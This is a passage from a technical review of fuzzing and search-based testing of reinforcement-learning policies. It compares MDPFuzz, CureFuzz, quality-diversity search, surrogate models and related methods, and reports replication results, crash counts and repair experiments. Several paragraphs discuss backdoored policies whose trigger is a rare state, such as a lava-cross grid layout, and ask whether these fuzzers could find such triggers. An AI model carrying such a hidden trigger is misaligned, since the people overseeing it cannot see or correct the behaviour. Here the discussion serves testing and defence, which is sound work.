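The evaluation had no random-testing baseline, so these numbers are hard to interpret. For the walker, the search found 1.9 crashes per 100 mutants. Kang and colleagues later tested random configurations on a policy trained with the same algorithm and measured a failure rate of 1.6%, which is only slightly lower. The two tests may have drawn their terrain differently, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little evidence that the search did better than random testing.

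Pang and colleagues compared MDPFuzz with a version that ignored density and kept a mutant only if it lowered the return. The full version found more crashes on every model. On ACAS Xu, the two versions found similar numbers of crashes for the first four hours. Then the version without density ran out of seeds and stopped, while the full version found 37 more crashes in the remaining eight hours. It is unclear why the seeds ran out, because the published pseudocode never removes a seed from the pool.

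Pang and colleagues also recorded which neurons were active in crash-triggering runs, normal runs and randomly mutated runs, and projected the activation patterns onto two dimensions. The crash-triggering runs formed clearly separate groups, while the randomly mutated runs mostly overlapped with the normal ones. A detector built on this data distinguished abnormal patterns from normal ones with an AUC above 0.78 for every model (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). Pang and colleagues conclude that MDPFuzz reaches unusual "internal logics" of the model that random mutation rarely reaches.

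The unusual activity in crashes may simply result from the fall itself. The patterns came from all the states of each run, including those in which the walker was already falling, and a falling walker's unusual joint angles and speeds naturally produce unusual activity. The finding shows that the policy's internal activity differs in crashes, which could help a monitor that watches a policy in use. Showing that density guidance matters would have required comparing the crashes it found with crashes found by random testing.

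Pang and colleagues used the crashes to repair the ACAS Xu networks. They labelled the frames of crash-triggering runs by hand with the best action, then trained the networks further on a mixture of these and ordinary frames. A second 12-hour search found 79% fewer crashes, and the average return on 3,000 ordinary runs stayed the same.

### What happened when others reran it

Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, reran the original code, then wrote their own version from the published pseudocode. The original code differed from the MDPFuzz paper in two important ways. It capped every ratio in the density formula at 1, so the density could only shrink during a run. It also updated the density models with only the first state and a tenth of the pairs, while the paper's method uses all the states and pairs. Pang and colleagues explained the second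 change as a compromise between speed and accuracy.

The code also had outright bugs. In Coop Navi, the pool stored references to the initial states instead of copies, so each episode changed the stored state as it ran, and the pool filled up with final states, in which the agents had already collided or finished. The Coop Navi code also calculated the small change needed to compute the sensitivity but never applied it. In the walker's code, a disabled check left about 20% of mutants identical to their parents.

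The most serious problem with the original comparison was the baseline. Code for the version without density existed only for the walker, and it still computed every density before ignoring it, which reduces the number of tests it can run in 12 hours. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original evaluation handicapped the baseline this way throughout, because Pang and colleagues suggested the same approach when asked about the missing code.

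For the rerun, Mazouni and Gotlieb fixed the bugs, restored the parameters from the paper and added a proper return-only fuzzer for each environment, which still chooses its seeds by sensitivity. They ran each method three times, for 24 hours in CARLA and 12 hours in the other environments. The return-only fuzzer found more failures in three of the four environments and generally ran as many tests as MDPFuzz in less than half the time. Density guidance helped only in CARLA. In Coop Navi, MDPFuzz did better only when the bugs were left in, which suggests that they were already present during the original evaluation.

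They used their own version of the code to run a more controlled comparison. Each method had the same budget of 5,000 tests, so the time MDPFuzz spent estimating densities did not count against it. They added three environments and a random-testing baseline, and held the simulators' random draws constant where they could. They ran each method five times, or three times in CARLA.

| Environment | Original code with fixes, equal time | New code, equal number of tests |
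|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Return-only better | Return-only better, with 175% more failures |
| Walker | Return-only better | No clear difference |
| Coop Navi | Return-only better | No clear difference |
| CARLA | MDPFuzz better | Return-only better, with 33% more failures |
| Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | Not tested | No clear difference |
| Taxi (fetching passengers on a grid) | Not tested | No clear difference |
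| Lunar Lander | Not tested | No clear difference, and no better than random |

The cause of the reversal in CARLA is uncertain. The two programs computed and updated the density differently, but with three runs per method, the reversal could also be due to chance. In the other environments, whose simulators are faster than CARLA's, the extra computation did not improve the results and more than doubled the total running time. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (2025), which presents a rival fuzzer, measured the added time at 0.97 seconds per iteration for the walker.

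Mazouni and Gotlieb varied the parameters to check whether poor choices had caused the disappointing result. Thresholds of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 made little difference because most densities were either close to zero or extremely large, as one would expect from a long product of ratios. None of the 20 combinations of K and γ they tried was consistently better than the others. They recommend the return-only fuzzer but say that more research is needed before extending this conclusion to coverage guidance in general.

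Both fuzzers beat random testing in six of the seven environments, so some kind of guidance helped. The exception was Lunar Lander. Because the landscape was fixed, the input was only two numbers, the horizontal and vertical force on the craft at the start. Mazouni and Gotlieb tested the policy on four million evenly spaced pairs and found that it failed on about 0.5% of them. The failures clustered in certain regions, so a good search should have found one cluster and stayed near it, but neither fuzzer did.

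### Neurons instead of states

A tester who can look inside the network can also measure neuron coverage, which the tool DeepXplore introduced in 2017. It treats neurons like lines of code. A neuron is covered if any test raises its output above a threshold such as 0.5, and the coverage is the fraction of neurons covered. Finer versions split each neuron's range of outputs on the training data into k sections and count the sections that the tests reach.

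Neuron coverage soon stops giving a fuzzer new neurons to cover. If a fuzzer keeps a mutant only when it covers a new neuron, it can keep at most 512 mutants for a policy with 512 neurons, and usually far fewer, because one run can cover hundreds of neurons. Pang and colleagues object to neuron coverage because it generally treats neurons separately and ignores how the states in a run depend on each other. Some later measures partly address this. For example, FalsifyAI, a method for neural controllers by Guo and colleagues, counts the neurons that stay active continuously for a given time.

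Trujillo, Linares-Vásquez and colleagues (2020), in *Does Neuron Coverage Matter for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, made a first attempt to test neuron coverage on policies. They trained two networks of different design to drive an underpowered car out of a valley, and recorded the fraction of active neurons and the total reward for each episode. The correlation was −0.06 for one network and −0.56 for the other. The network with higher average coverage during training (95% against 86%) reached the goal in fewer of its test episodes (42% against 77%).

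Trujillo and colleagues reasonably conclude that neuron coverage is not enough to judge such a network, but their experiment doesn't settle whether coverage is useful to a fuzzer. A tester might even welcome a negative correlation, because it would mean that high-coverage episodes tend to earn low reward. Trujillo and colleagues attribute the correlation to exploration, in which the agent tries many unhelpful actions. If they are right, coverage and reward both changed as training went on, and the correlation is little help in predicting which inputs make a finished policy fail. They also tested only one simple task, and call the study preliminary.

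In *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL*, Tappler and Lorber (2024) used a learned model of Super Mario Bros. to select test cases for an agent that plays the game. Careful selection found more failures, but the tests that found them did not necessarily have high neuron coverage.

The evidence from ordinary neural networks is no more encouraging. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) tried to replicate a study in which a coverage-driven method found fewer defects than a method that followed the network's gradients. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) examined a leading example of the more elaborate measures, which is based on how neuron outputs vary together. They point out that adding a test to a suite can lower its coverage under this measure, and that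 the result depends on the order of the tests. The density in MDPFuzz also depends on order, because each unfamiliar run changes the model used to judge the next one.

### Whether coverage predicts failure

Wan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Coverage-guided fuzzing for deep reinforcement learning systems*, report that their fuzzer, DRLFuzz, generated 60% more failed cases than random search, and that the cases were 4.6 to 14.1% more diverse by average distance. A comparison with random search cannot separate the effect of coverage from that of the fuzzer's other components. MDPFuzz also beat random testing in most environments, and it did as well or better without its coverage component. The same caution applies to the most productive fuzzer in Kang and colleagues' comparison, an updated version of MDPFuzz that they adopted because of the replication study. They attribute its lead largely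 to speed.

Coverage is probably less useful for fuzzing policies than for fuzzing programs. A fuzzer can measure how unfamiliar a run was only after the run has finished and the oracle has labelled it, so coverage helps only if mutants of unfamiliar seeds fail more often than mutants of other seeds. In a program, a newly reached branch often leads to further code that no other input can reach. But an unfamiliar run of a walker may just be a stable walk over oddly shaped ground, with no failures among similar runs. A drop in return is more direct evidence of trouble, because it often means that the walker has already stumbled or slowed down.

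On the available evidence, neither the density of visited states nor neuron coverage reliably predicts policy failures. The evidence against density is fairly strong for MDPFuzz's density model, but weaker for other ways of measuring how new a state is, which the replication did not test.

Lin, Meng and Zheng argue in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that return guidance also becomes ineffective on well-trained agents, whose rewards stay high almost everywhere. A backdoor triggered by a rare state would be an extreme case, because the return can stay normal until the complete trigger appears, so a fuzzer guided only by return could not tell when it was getting close. Coverage would help only if states close to the trigger looked unfamiliar. In Ashcraft and Karra's grid world, where the trigger is a cross of lava, a strip of lava one square away from completing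 the cross is an ordinary layout. Neither Pang and colleagues nor Mazouni and Gotlieb tested a backdoored policy.

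## Fuzzing for novelty and diversity, compared with random testing

The replication of MDPFuzz left open whether a different measure of novelty would do better. Four other methods measure or use novelty differently. CureFuzz measures it with a small neural network, and SeqDivFuzz stops runs that resemble earlier ones. A diffusion-based fuzzer generates new tests instead of mutating old ones, and quality-diversity search keeps the worst run for each type of behaviour. Kang and colleagues compared these four methods with a revised MDPFuzz and with random testing. Random testing beat all four on two of the three tasks.

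### Novelty as prediction error

*Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* describes how CureFuzz works. It uses two small networks with the same architecture. The target network T has random weights that never change, so its output for a state is meaningless but always the same. The fuzzer trains the predictor network P to reproduce T's output for the states that the tested policy visits. The prediction error for a state s is

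E(s) = ‖T(s) − P(s)‖²

It is small for states similar to those in P's training data and tends to be large for unfamiliar ones. The idea comes from random network distillation, a technique for encouraging learning agents to explore.

For example, suppose T's output for some state is 0.8 and P's is 0.2, which gives an error of 0.36. After P has trained on several similar states, its output for the same state might be 0.7, which would reduce the error to 0.01. The novelty of a run is the average error over its states, so it doesn't shrink or explode with the length of the run as MDPFuzz's density does. It is also faster to compute. For the walker, the fuzzer's own calculations took 0.011 seconds per iteration, compared with 0.97 for MDPFuzz.

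CureFuzz chooses seeds in proportion to a score called energy:

energy = e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + γd

Here r is the return, i is the novelty, and d is the distance between the final states of two runs, one from the seed and one from a slightly changed copy. The constants α, β and γ weight the three terms. The fuzzer therefore gives priority to seeds that lead to low returns, unfamiliar states, or final states that change a lot when the seed changes slightly. It stores a mutant if the mutant's run is novel enough or has a lower return than its parent's.

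In the original evaluation, CureFuzz found an average of 658 walker crashes in 12 hours, compared with 367 without its novelty component and 126 for MDPFuzz. Removing the component lowered the count for all five tested models, most sharply for the CARLA driving model trained by reinforcement learning, from 295 to 46. This is better evidence for novelty guidance than the replication found for MDPFuzz's density model. However, the evaluation had no random-testing baseline, and it used MDPFuzz's original code, in which Mazouni and Gotlieb later found serious bugs.

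### Stopping runs early

SeqDivFuzz is designed to save simulation time by stopping runs that are unlikely to show anything new. As Kang and colleagues describe it, the fuzzer keeps a sample of reference runs, called golden sequences. During a new run, a Siamese network, which measures how similar two inputs are, compares the states so far with these references. A voting rule then determines whether the run continues.

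If the fuzzer stops a 300-step run after 60 steps, it saves 80% of the simulation. But a run can look familiar for 250 steps and then end in an unusual fall, which the fuzzer would miss. *Fuzz Testing for Sequential Decision-making Model with Intervening Inert Sequences* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents IIFuzzing, a fuzzer that instead learns to predict which runs will not end in failure and stops those. In four common test set-ups, it found 16.7% to 54.5% more failures than recent fuzzers in the same time. It can still miss failures when its predictions are wrong.

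### Generating tests with a diffusion model

Random mutation can easily produce an impossible test, such as one with two cars in the same place. In *Generative model-based testing on decision-making policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2023) instead train a diffusion model to generate the tests. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from examples. After training, it can turn pure noise, step by step, into a new example similar to the training data. Here the training examples are normal test inputs, so the generated ones are likely to be valid too.

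A model trained only on normal inputs would mostly produce ordinary tests, so the fuzzer runs the policy on the generated tests and fine-tunes the model to produce more tests that end in unfamiliar states. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* criticises this method for wasting information by ignoring everything before the final state. But in the same paper's evaluation, the diffusion-based fuzzer found 185 crashes in Coop Navi, the task in which three agents share a space, while CureFuzz found 85. The diffusion-based fuzzer's crashes were concentrated near the edges of the permitted area, and CureFuzz's were more spread out.

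### Keeping the worst run of each type

Quality-diversity search defines types of behaviour in advance and looks for the worst run of each type. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, describe each run by two numbers. For the walker, these are its distance from the goal and the angle of its hull, both averaged over the run. The two numbers place the run in one cell of a 50 × 50 grid, called the archive. The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, repeats three steps:

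1. Choose a starting condition from the archive and mutate it.
2. Run the policy and calculate the return and the two behaviour numbers.
3. Store the mutant if its cell is empty, or if its return is lower than that of the run already there.

Suppose a cell holds a run with a return of 240. A new run in the same cell with a return of 180 would replace it, but one with a return of 250 would not. The search would store the run with 250 in an empty cell, even if other cells held runs with lower returns. The search therefore keeps working on many types of behaviour instead of concentrating on one weakness.

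Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues gave each method 5,000 tests and repeated the experiment ten times. MAP-Elites found 30% more failures than random testing on the walker, 12% more in Taxi and up to 206% more in Lunar Lander. In Lunar Lander, its failures also filled 189% more cells than those from random testing, but there was no clear difference in diversity on the other two tasks.

Even the Lunar Lander result depends on the measure of diversity. The failures were varied in how the craft first touched the ground, but the final states of the failing runs were up to 30% closer together than in random testing. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the craft touched down in many different places and then often hit the same edge of the landscape.

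The choice of numbers used to describe behaviour also affects how many failures the search finds. On the walker, MAP-Elites found at least 11.5% more failures than random testing with each of the four pairs of numbers tried. Novelty search, a variant that ignores the return, found between 90% more and about 20% fewer, depending on the pair. In *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues avoid hand-picking these numbers by defining types of behaviour from repeated runs with random variation. They report more diverse failures without a significant loss in the number found.

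### Six methods on three tasks

Kang and colleagues published their comparison in July 2026. They ran each method for 12 hours, five times per task, on clean policies that failed 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% of random tests. The initial pool contained 10,000 seeds for the valley car, 1,000 for the walker and 100 for CARLA. They counted a crash only if a second policy succeeded from the same start. The table gives the average number of unique crashes and, in brackets, the percentage of tests that produced one.

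| Method | Valley car | Walker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 (0.91%) | 8,026 (1.81%) | 157 (6.6%) |
| MDPFuzz, revised | 5,861 (1.31%) | 11,945 (3.32%) | 291 (15.2%) |
| Quality-diversity search | 5,455 (1.20%) | 7,330 (5.56%) | 195 (9.0%) |
| Diffusion-based | 1,210 (0.49%) | 1,050 (1.04%) | 188 (7.9%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 (1.21%) | 1,000 (1.14%) | 140 (6.3%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 (1.21%) | 97 (1.32%) | 77 (3.8%) |

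MDPFuzz came first on every task, but this was the version updated after the replication, so the result is not evidence for coverage guidance. Its lead in CARLA is also less certain than it looks from the averages, because the standard deviation across its five runs was 55% of the mean, or about 160 crashes, while its lead over random testing was 134. Kang and colleagues report that MDPFuzz's overall lead is statistically significant, but five runs are too few to show this for CARLA alone. Even if two methods were equally good, one of them would win all five paired comparisons with probability 2 × 0.5⁵, or 6.25%, which is above the study's 5% threshold.

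The valley car is a weak test of a fuzzer because only the car's starting position varied. The thousands of unique crashes therefore differ only in starting position, and a tester could find the ranges that fail by trying evenly spaced positions.

### Speed and seeds

The number of crashes depends on how many tests a method runs and how often those tests fail. On the walker, random testing completed about 445,000 tests, MDPFuzz 359,000, quality-diversity search 132,000 and SeqDivFuzz 7,400. MDPFuzz found more crashes than quality-diversity search because it ran tests faster, even though a smaller share of them failed. It also found more crashes than random testing, which was faster still, because MDPFuzz's tests failed almost twice as often.

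Speed hardly mattered in CARLA, because the simulator is so slow that every method completed between 1,900 and 2,400 tests. The ranking there follows the failure percentages, so percentages are more useful than counts to testers with a slow simulator. Quality-diversity search had the highest failure percentage on the walker. Part of its advantage may come from its archive, which keeps starting conditions that have already caused failures so that the search can mutate them again. The published version of MDPFuzz doesn't do this. Mutating a known failure is an easy way to get another one, but the new failure may well have the same cause.

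CureFuzz's result on the walker looks like an artefact. CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 crashes in each of the five runs, and the initial pool also contained 1,000 seeds. The most likely explanation is that the code allows only one crash per initial seed. Kang and colleagues note that CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz both discard seeds aggressively and ran out of them before the 12-hour limit, within four hours on the valley car and eight on the walker. They also attribute CureFuzz's low count to the time spent training its predictor network. That seems less important, since a random test of the walker took about 0.1 seconds and the extra calculations took 0.011 seconds in CureFuzz's own evaluation, though on different hardware.

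### How different the crashes were

Kang and colleagues grouped the crashes by starting configuration and, separately, by trajectory. They conclude that SeqDivFuzz tends to find more diverse crash behaviour, but their results for the walker contradict this. In one passage, they report that SeqDivFuzz had the highest trajectory diversity, with eight groups. In their table, however, eight is its average number of groups by starting configuration. It has only two groups by trajectory, the minimum that the clustering allows, so the walker started from varied configurations but fell in similar ways. A later passage describes the result correctly.

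Counted by trajectory, quality-diversity search averaged 16.4 groups on the walker, compared with 15.8 for random testing and 13.0 for MDPFuzz. The difference between the first two is much smaller than the variation between runs. In CARLA, the diffusion-based fuzzer found the most groups (10.4), and SeqDivFuzz and CureFuzz also found more than random testing (6.2), although their results varied widely. MDPFuzz found the most crashes (291), but they formed only two groups, so a developer looking for different problems to fix might learn more from the 157 crashes that random testing found.

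The different methods also found crashes from almost entirely different seeds. Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that the fuzzers explore different regions, and they recommend combining them. Combining them may be sensible, but the low overlap is weak evidence for it, because each starting configuration of the walker has 15 numbers and two fuzzers can search the same region for hours without trying exactly the same start. A useful control would be to compare two repetitions of random testing, which might overlap just as little.

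Another of their experiments suggests that the crashes have a lot in common. They trained each classifier on one method's crashes to recognise the last 25 steps before the walker crashed. The classifiers were at least 93% accurate on data from every other method, compared with about 70% for always answering "no crash". This is only partial evidence of a common cause, because a falling robot probably looks much the same whatever made it fall.

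### Repairing the policy

Developers can also use the crashes to retrain the policy. In CureFuzz's original evaluation, researchers repaired the ACAS Xu networks the same way Pang and colleagues had, and CureFuzz then found 73% fewer crashes. But testing a repair with the fuzzer that supplied the crashes can overstate the benefit, because the repair may fix only the kinds of failure that fuzzer tends to find.

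Kang and colleagues checked for this by testing each repaired walker policy with all six methods. For each repair, they combined 10,000 single steps from one method's crashes with 90,000 steps from the policy's original training data. They gave each crash step ten times the weight of a normal one, so crash steps made up slightly more than half of the training samples. The table shows how the number of crashes changed in new 12-hour searches by three of the six methods.

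| Source of the crashes used for repair | Tested with random testing | Tested with MDPFuzz | Tested with quality-diversity search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8% | −24% | −51% |
| MDPFuzz | −11% | −20% | −59% |
| Quality-diversity search | +15% | +31% | −42% |
| Diffusion-based | +28% | +15% | +3% |
| CureFuzz | +48% | +26% | −58% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −18% | −7% | −79% |

When each repaired policy was tested with the fuzzer that had supplied its crashes, repair with crashes from quality-diversity search worked best, reducing the number of crashes found by 42%. But random testing and MDPFuzz both found more crashes in that policy than they had before the repair. After repair with CureFuzz's crashes, random testing found almost 50% more crashes. Kang and colleagues suggest that CureFuzz finds highly abnormal situations, and that training on these shifts the policy away from the situations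 it normally encounters.

Only the repair with SeqDivFuzz's crashes lowered the crash count for all six methods. The paper's text reports improvements of 17.5% to 79.5%, but the lowest values in its table are 2.0% for CureFuzz and 6.7% for MDPFuzz. SeqDivFuzz had found only 85 crashes before the repair, so a useful repair does not require a large number of crashes.

The crash counts are an unreliable measure of repair. Before any repair, quality-diversity search found 2,418 crashes in this experiment but 7,330 in the main comparison. Random testing found 4,399 instead of 8,026. At its usual failure percentage, that would mean it completed only about 244,000 tests instead of 445,000. If testing speed varied this much between experiments, it could also have affected the results after repair. CureFuzz's count has the opposite problem of varying too little. It stayed between 785 and 804 whichever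 repair the policy had received, which would be expected if the number of seeds limits it.

Kang and colleagues also tested the six repaired policies on the same 1,000 random configurations as the original policy, which had failed on 16. The policy repaired with random testing's crashes failed on 26. The other five failed on between 13 and 19, and differences that small from the original could easily be chance. Most of the failures were new. For example, the policy repaired with the crashes from quality-diversity search failed on 19 configurations, 15 of which the original had passed. Some of these new failures could be due to randomness in the simulator, but they are a good reason to test a repaired policy on cases that it passed before the repair.

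### Rarer failures and backdoors

Kang and colleagues chose policies that are robust by the standards of fuzzing research, but the policies' failures are still easy to find. Random testing needs 186 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the walker fail, which would take about 18 seconds at the speed it reached in the comparison. In CARLA, it would need about 40 tests and 12 minutes. The 12-hour counts therefore mostly measure how quickly a method finds more failures after the first.

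A developer whose policy fails once in a million episodes would want to know how long each method takes to find the first failure. At that rate, random testing of the walker would have only a 36% chance of finding one in 12 hours, so guidance could help much more. The closest evidence comes from the Lunar Lander policy in the MDPFuzz replication, although it failed far more often, on about 0.5% of starting conditions. MDPFuzz did no better than random testing there, while MAP-Elites found up to three times as many failures on the same task in its own evaluation.

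Kang and colleagues didn't test any policies with planted backdoors, so their ranking may not apply to backdoors. If the trigger is a rare state that appears late in a run, SeqDivFuzz could stop the run before the trigger appears, because a backdoored policy behaves normally until then. Quality-diversity search would probably keep a triggered run in its archive if the run had an unusually low return or a new type of behaviour. It could then find related cases by mutation, but it would first have to reach the trigger by chance. None of the six methods can find patch triggers, because they vary only the starting conditions.

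## Searching over initial states with failure predictors and reference runs

The fuzzers that Kang and colleagues compared start without information about where a policy is likely to fail, although some is usually available. A policy fails many times during training, and its developer may have recorded the starting conditions of those failures. Some starting conditions are also plainly harder than others because of the task itself. Searches that use this information have found much rarer failures than those in that comparison.

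### Learning from weaker versions of the policy

Uesato and colleagues wanted to find the rare falls of the humanoid policy described earlier. A neural network could learn which starting poses are dangerous, but only from many examples of falls, and the finished policy falls too rarely to supply them. They therefore used earlier versions of the policy, which fell more often:

1. During training, record each episode's starting condition x, whether the policy failed, and a description θ of the version that ran. θ contains the stage of training and the amount of random noise added to the actions. Leave out the beginning of training, when the policy fails from almost anywhere.
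2. Train a network f(x, θ) to predict the probability of failure.
3. Draw a large random sample of starting conditions (1,000 for a driving task, 10,000 for the humanoid) and run the final policy only from the one with the highest prediction. Repeat with new samples until the policy fails.

This saves time because simulating an episode takes much longer than making a prediction. In the median case, the search needed 5 episodes to find a crash in the driving task, compared with 1,000 for random testing. For the humanoid, the search needed 33 episodes, compared with 110,000. The search found a fall in about 6 minutes, or 76 minutes including the time to train the predictor, while random testing took 77 hours.

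A simpler alternative is to rerun the starting conditions that caused failures in training, most recent first. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes. One of the five policies had learned to handle all of these starting conditions, although it still failed from others.

The method assumes that earlier versions fail in ways related to the final policy's failures. Uesato and colleagues illustrate this with a failure probability that splits into two factors:

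f(x, θ) = g(x) × h(θ)

Here g measures how dangerous a start is for any version, and h measures how prone a version is to failure. If an early version fails 100 times as often as the final one, it produces examples of failure for learning g at 100 times the rate. A wrong estimate of h doesn't affect the search, because it multiplies every prediction for the final policy by the same number and leaves the ranking of starts unchanged. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that real failure probabilities don't separate exactly into these two factors, and that the method is insufficient if the final policy's failures look nothing like the earlier ones.

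### Estimating the failure rate from biased tests

A tester who concentrates on dangerous starts will see too many failures to read the failure rate off directly. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving less weight to failures from starts that the tester chose too often. If p(x) is the probability density of a start in normal use and q(x) its density in the tests, the estimate from n tests is

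P̂ = (1/n) Σ W_t C_t, with W_t = p(x_t) / q(x_t)

where C_t is 1 if test t failed and 0 otherwise. The estimate is unbiased because q cancels out of its expected value:

∫ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x) dx = ∫ p(x) f(x) dx

The right-hand side is the true failure rate, where f(x) now means the true probability of failure from x. The cancellation works only if q is above zero at every initial state from which the policy can fail.

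Uesato and colleagues prove that the estimate of the failure rate has the lowest variance when initial states are sampled from a distribution q(x) proportional to p(x)√f(x), where p is the distribution of initial states in normal use and f(x) is the probability of failure from x. To sample from q, the tester draws an initial state from p and accepts it with probability √f(x), using the predictor in place of the true f. A poor predictor makes the estimate noisier but not biased, as long as the predictor never outputs exactly zero.

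For example, suppose 1% of starts are steep, and the policy fails from 4% of those and from one in a million of the rest. The acceptance probabilities are √0.04 = 0.2 and √0.000001 = 0.001, so the tester accepts on average 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00299 of the starts drawn. Steep starts make up 67% of the tests instead of 1%. Each failure from a steep start counts as 0.00299/0.2 ≈ 0.015 of a failure, and each failure from an ordinary start counts as 0.00299/0.001 = 2.99. Random testing would need about 46 times as many tests for the same precision.

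Uesato and colleagues measured how many episodes it takes to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three 95% of the time. With the predictor, the driving task needed 750 episodes instead of the 11,000 needed with random testing, and the humanoid needed 15,000 instead of 510,000. The savings are smaller than in the search for a first failure because an accurate estimate has to cover every kind of failure. If the predictor badly underrates one kind, most estimates will miss it and be too low, while an occasional estimate will include it and be far too high. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones, which at worst takes twice as many episodes as random testing alone.

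### How far earlier failures carry over

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, provide a direct check of the assumption about earlier versions. They took starting conditions from the training logs of three policies and ran the final policy on them again. Their failure rates and counts of changed results imply the following approximate figures:

| Task | Final policy failed, among starts that failed in training | Final policy failed, among starts that passed in training |
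|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 40% | 0.5% |
| Keeping a humanoid upright | 41% | 4% |
| Driving on a track from camera images | 62% | 6% |

A start that failed in training was therefore roughly 10 to 90 times as likely to fail under the final policy as one that passed, which supports the assumption. But far more starts had passed, and these still produced about 30% of the final policy's failures in parking, 57% for the humanoid and 44% in driving. Some starts may have changed outcome by chance, since Xu and colleagues ran each one only once.

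### Climbing towards predicted failures

Uesato and colleagues pick the most dangerous start from a random sample, while *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) improves a start step by step. Its tool, Indago, trains a small neural network on the starting conditions and results recorded in the training log. The search uses this network as a surrogate for the simulator because it takes less compute, and runs the simulator only on the start it finally chooses.

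In the parking task, a start consists of the target space, the car's position and heading, and the spaces already occupied. Indago's hill climbing makes several changed copies of a start, keeps the one with the highest predicted risk and repeats. Indago chooses what to change by calculating how strongly each value in the start affects the prediction. If turning the car a little raises the predicted risk most, it turns the car further. Indago also has a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of starts and swaps parts between them, for example combining one start's target space with another's parked cars. Both searches can begin from random starts or from starts that failed in training.

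Biagiola and Tonella used each method to generate 100 starts per task and repeated the experiment ten times. The table shows the average number of starts that made the policy fail.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest prediction in a random sample, as in Uesato and colleagues | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Hill climbing from training failures | 13 | 3 | 11 |
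| Genetic algorithm from training failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |

Biagiola and Tonella recommend hill climbing and report that it finds 50% more failures than the sampling method, or about 9 on average instead of 6, but the two methods were equal in parking. They also report that its failures are 78% more diverse. To measure diversity, they clustered the failing starts from all methods and calculated the share of clusters each method reached, which averaged 86% for hill climbing and 48% for sampling. This measure partly rewards finding more failures, since a method that finds only one can reach only one cluster.

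The failures were avoidable. When Biagiola and Tonella continued training the policies on the failing starts, each policy learned to succeed from them.

Simply rerunning the training failures produced 31 failures in parking, more than either search, and 13 in driving. Indago's best versions start from known failures and may return to them, so it is unclear how many of the failures they found were new. Xu and colleagues counted only starts that had not already failed in training. In their driving experiment, a genetic algorithm guided by their own predictor found about 37 failures in 50 tests, but 33 were exact copies of known ones. The same algorithm guided by an Indago-style network found an average of only 0.4 new failures. The 42 failures in Biagiola and Tonella's driving task may therefore include many repeats.

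Training can also produce too few failures for the surrogate to learn from, and near misses are then a useful signal. In a second experiment with easier training conditions, the parking log had 17 useful failures and the driving log had 13. Biagiola and Tonella then trained the surrogate to predict how close the policy came to failing, for example how far the car strayed from the middle of the road. In driving, this version found 10 failures per 100 tests, compared with 3 for the version trained on pass or fail.

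### Other surrogate models

Several researchers have since tried to improve Indago. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) added diversity among the initial states as a second goal for the search. Two bachelor's theses from Delft replaced Indago's neural network. *Surrogate Reloaded* (Montero González, 2025) used Bayesian neural networks, which also estimate how uncertain their predictions are. *XGBoost as a Surrogate Model for Testing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Ramai, 2025) used XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees.

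On Indago's parking data, 44% of the starts that XGBoost labelled as failures were failures, compared with 10% for the neural network. But when each model guided a genetic algorithm, XGBoost led to only 18% more failures (17.7 against 15.0). Diversity improved more, with XGBoost's failures covering 83% of the clusters instead of 44%. Better predictions do not produce proportionally more failures, perhaps because the search needs only a rough direction and concentrates on a small part of the possible starts.

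DreamTest's surrogate is a world model, a network that simulates the whole episode, whereas Indago's network predicts the probability of failure directly from the initial state. At each simulated step, the world model predicts the policy's next action, how the situation changes, the probability that the episode ends there and the probability that such an ending is a failure. Suppose a simulated drive has a 20% chance of ending at the first step, with a 90% chance that this is a crash, and otherwise ends at the second step, with a 10% chance of a crash. Its score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. DreamTest averages this score over several simulated episodes.

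Xu and colleagues used each method to propose 50 initial states and counted the new failures. They combined the predictions of ten models of each type and tried up to three search algorithms.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest with its best search | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Best other surrogate with its best search | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
| Best of MDPFuzz, random testing and (in parking only) Bartlett and colleagues' search | 5.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 |

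The lead over the other surrogates was statistically significant in parking and driving but not for the humanoid. Simulating the episode helped most in driving, where the result depends on how the car handles each bend. It barely changed prediction quality for the humanoid, probably because the starting pose largely determines whether the robot falls.

### Recombining whole episodes

Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, predict failures from the states an episode passes through. Their tool, STARLA, first groups similar states by their Q-values, which are the policy network's estimates of the return from each possible action. Two states belong to the same group if, for every action, the Q-value divided by a chosen number d rounds up to the same whole number. With d = 1, states with Q-values (4.2, 3.7) and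 (4.9, 3.1) both become (5, 4), but (5.1, 3.7) becomes (6, 4).

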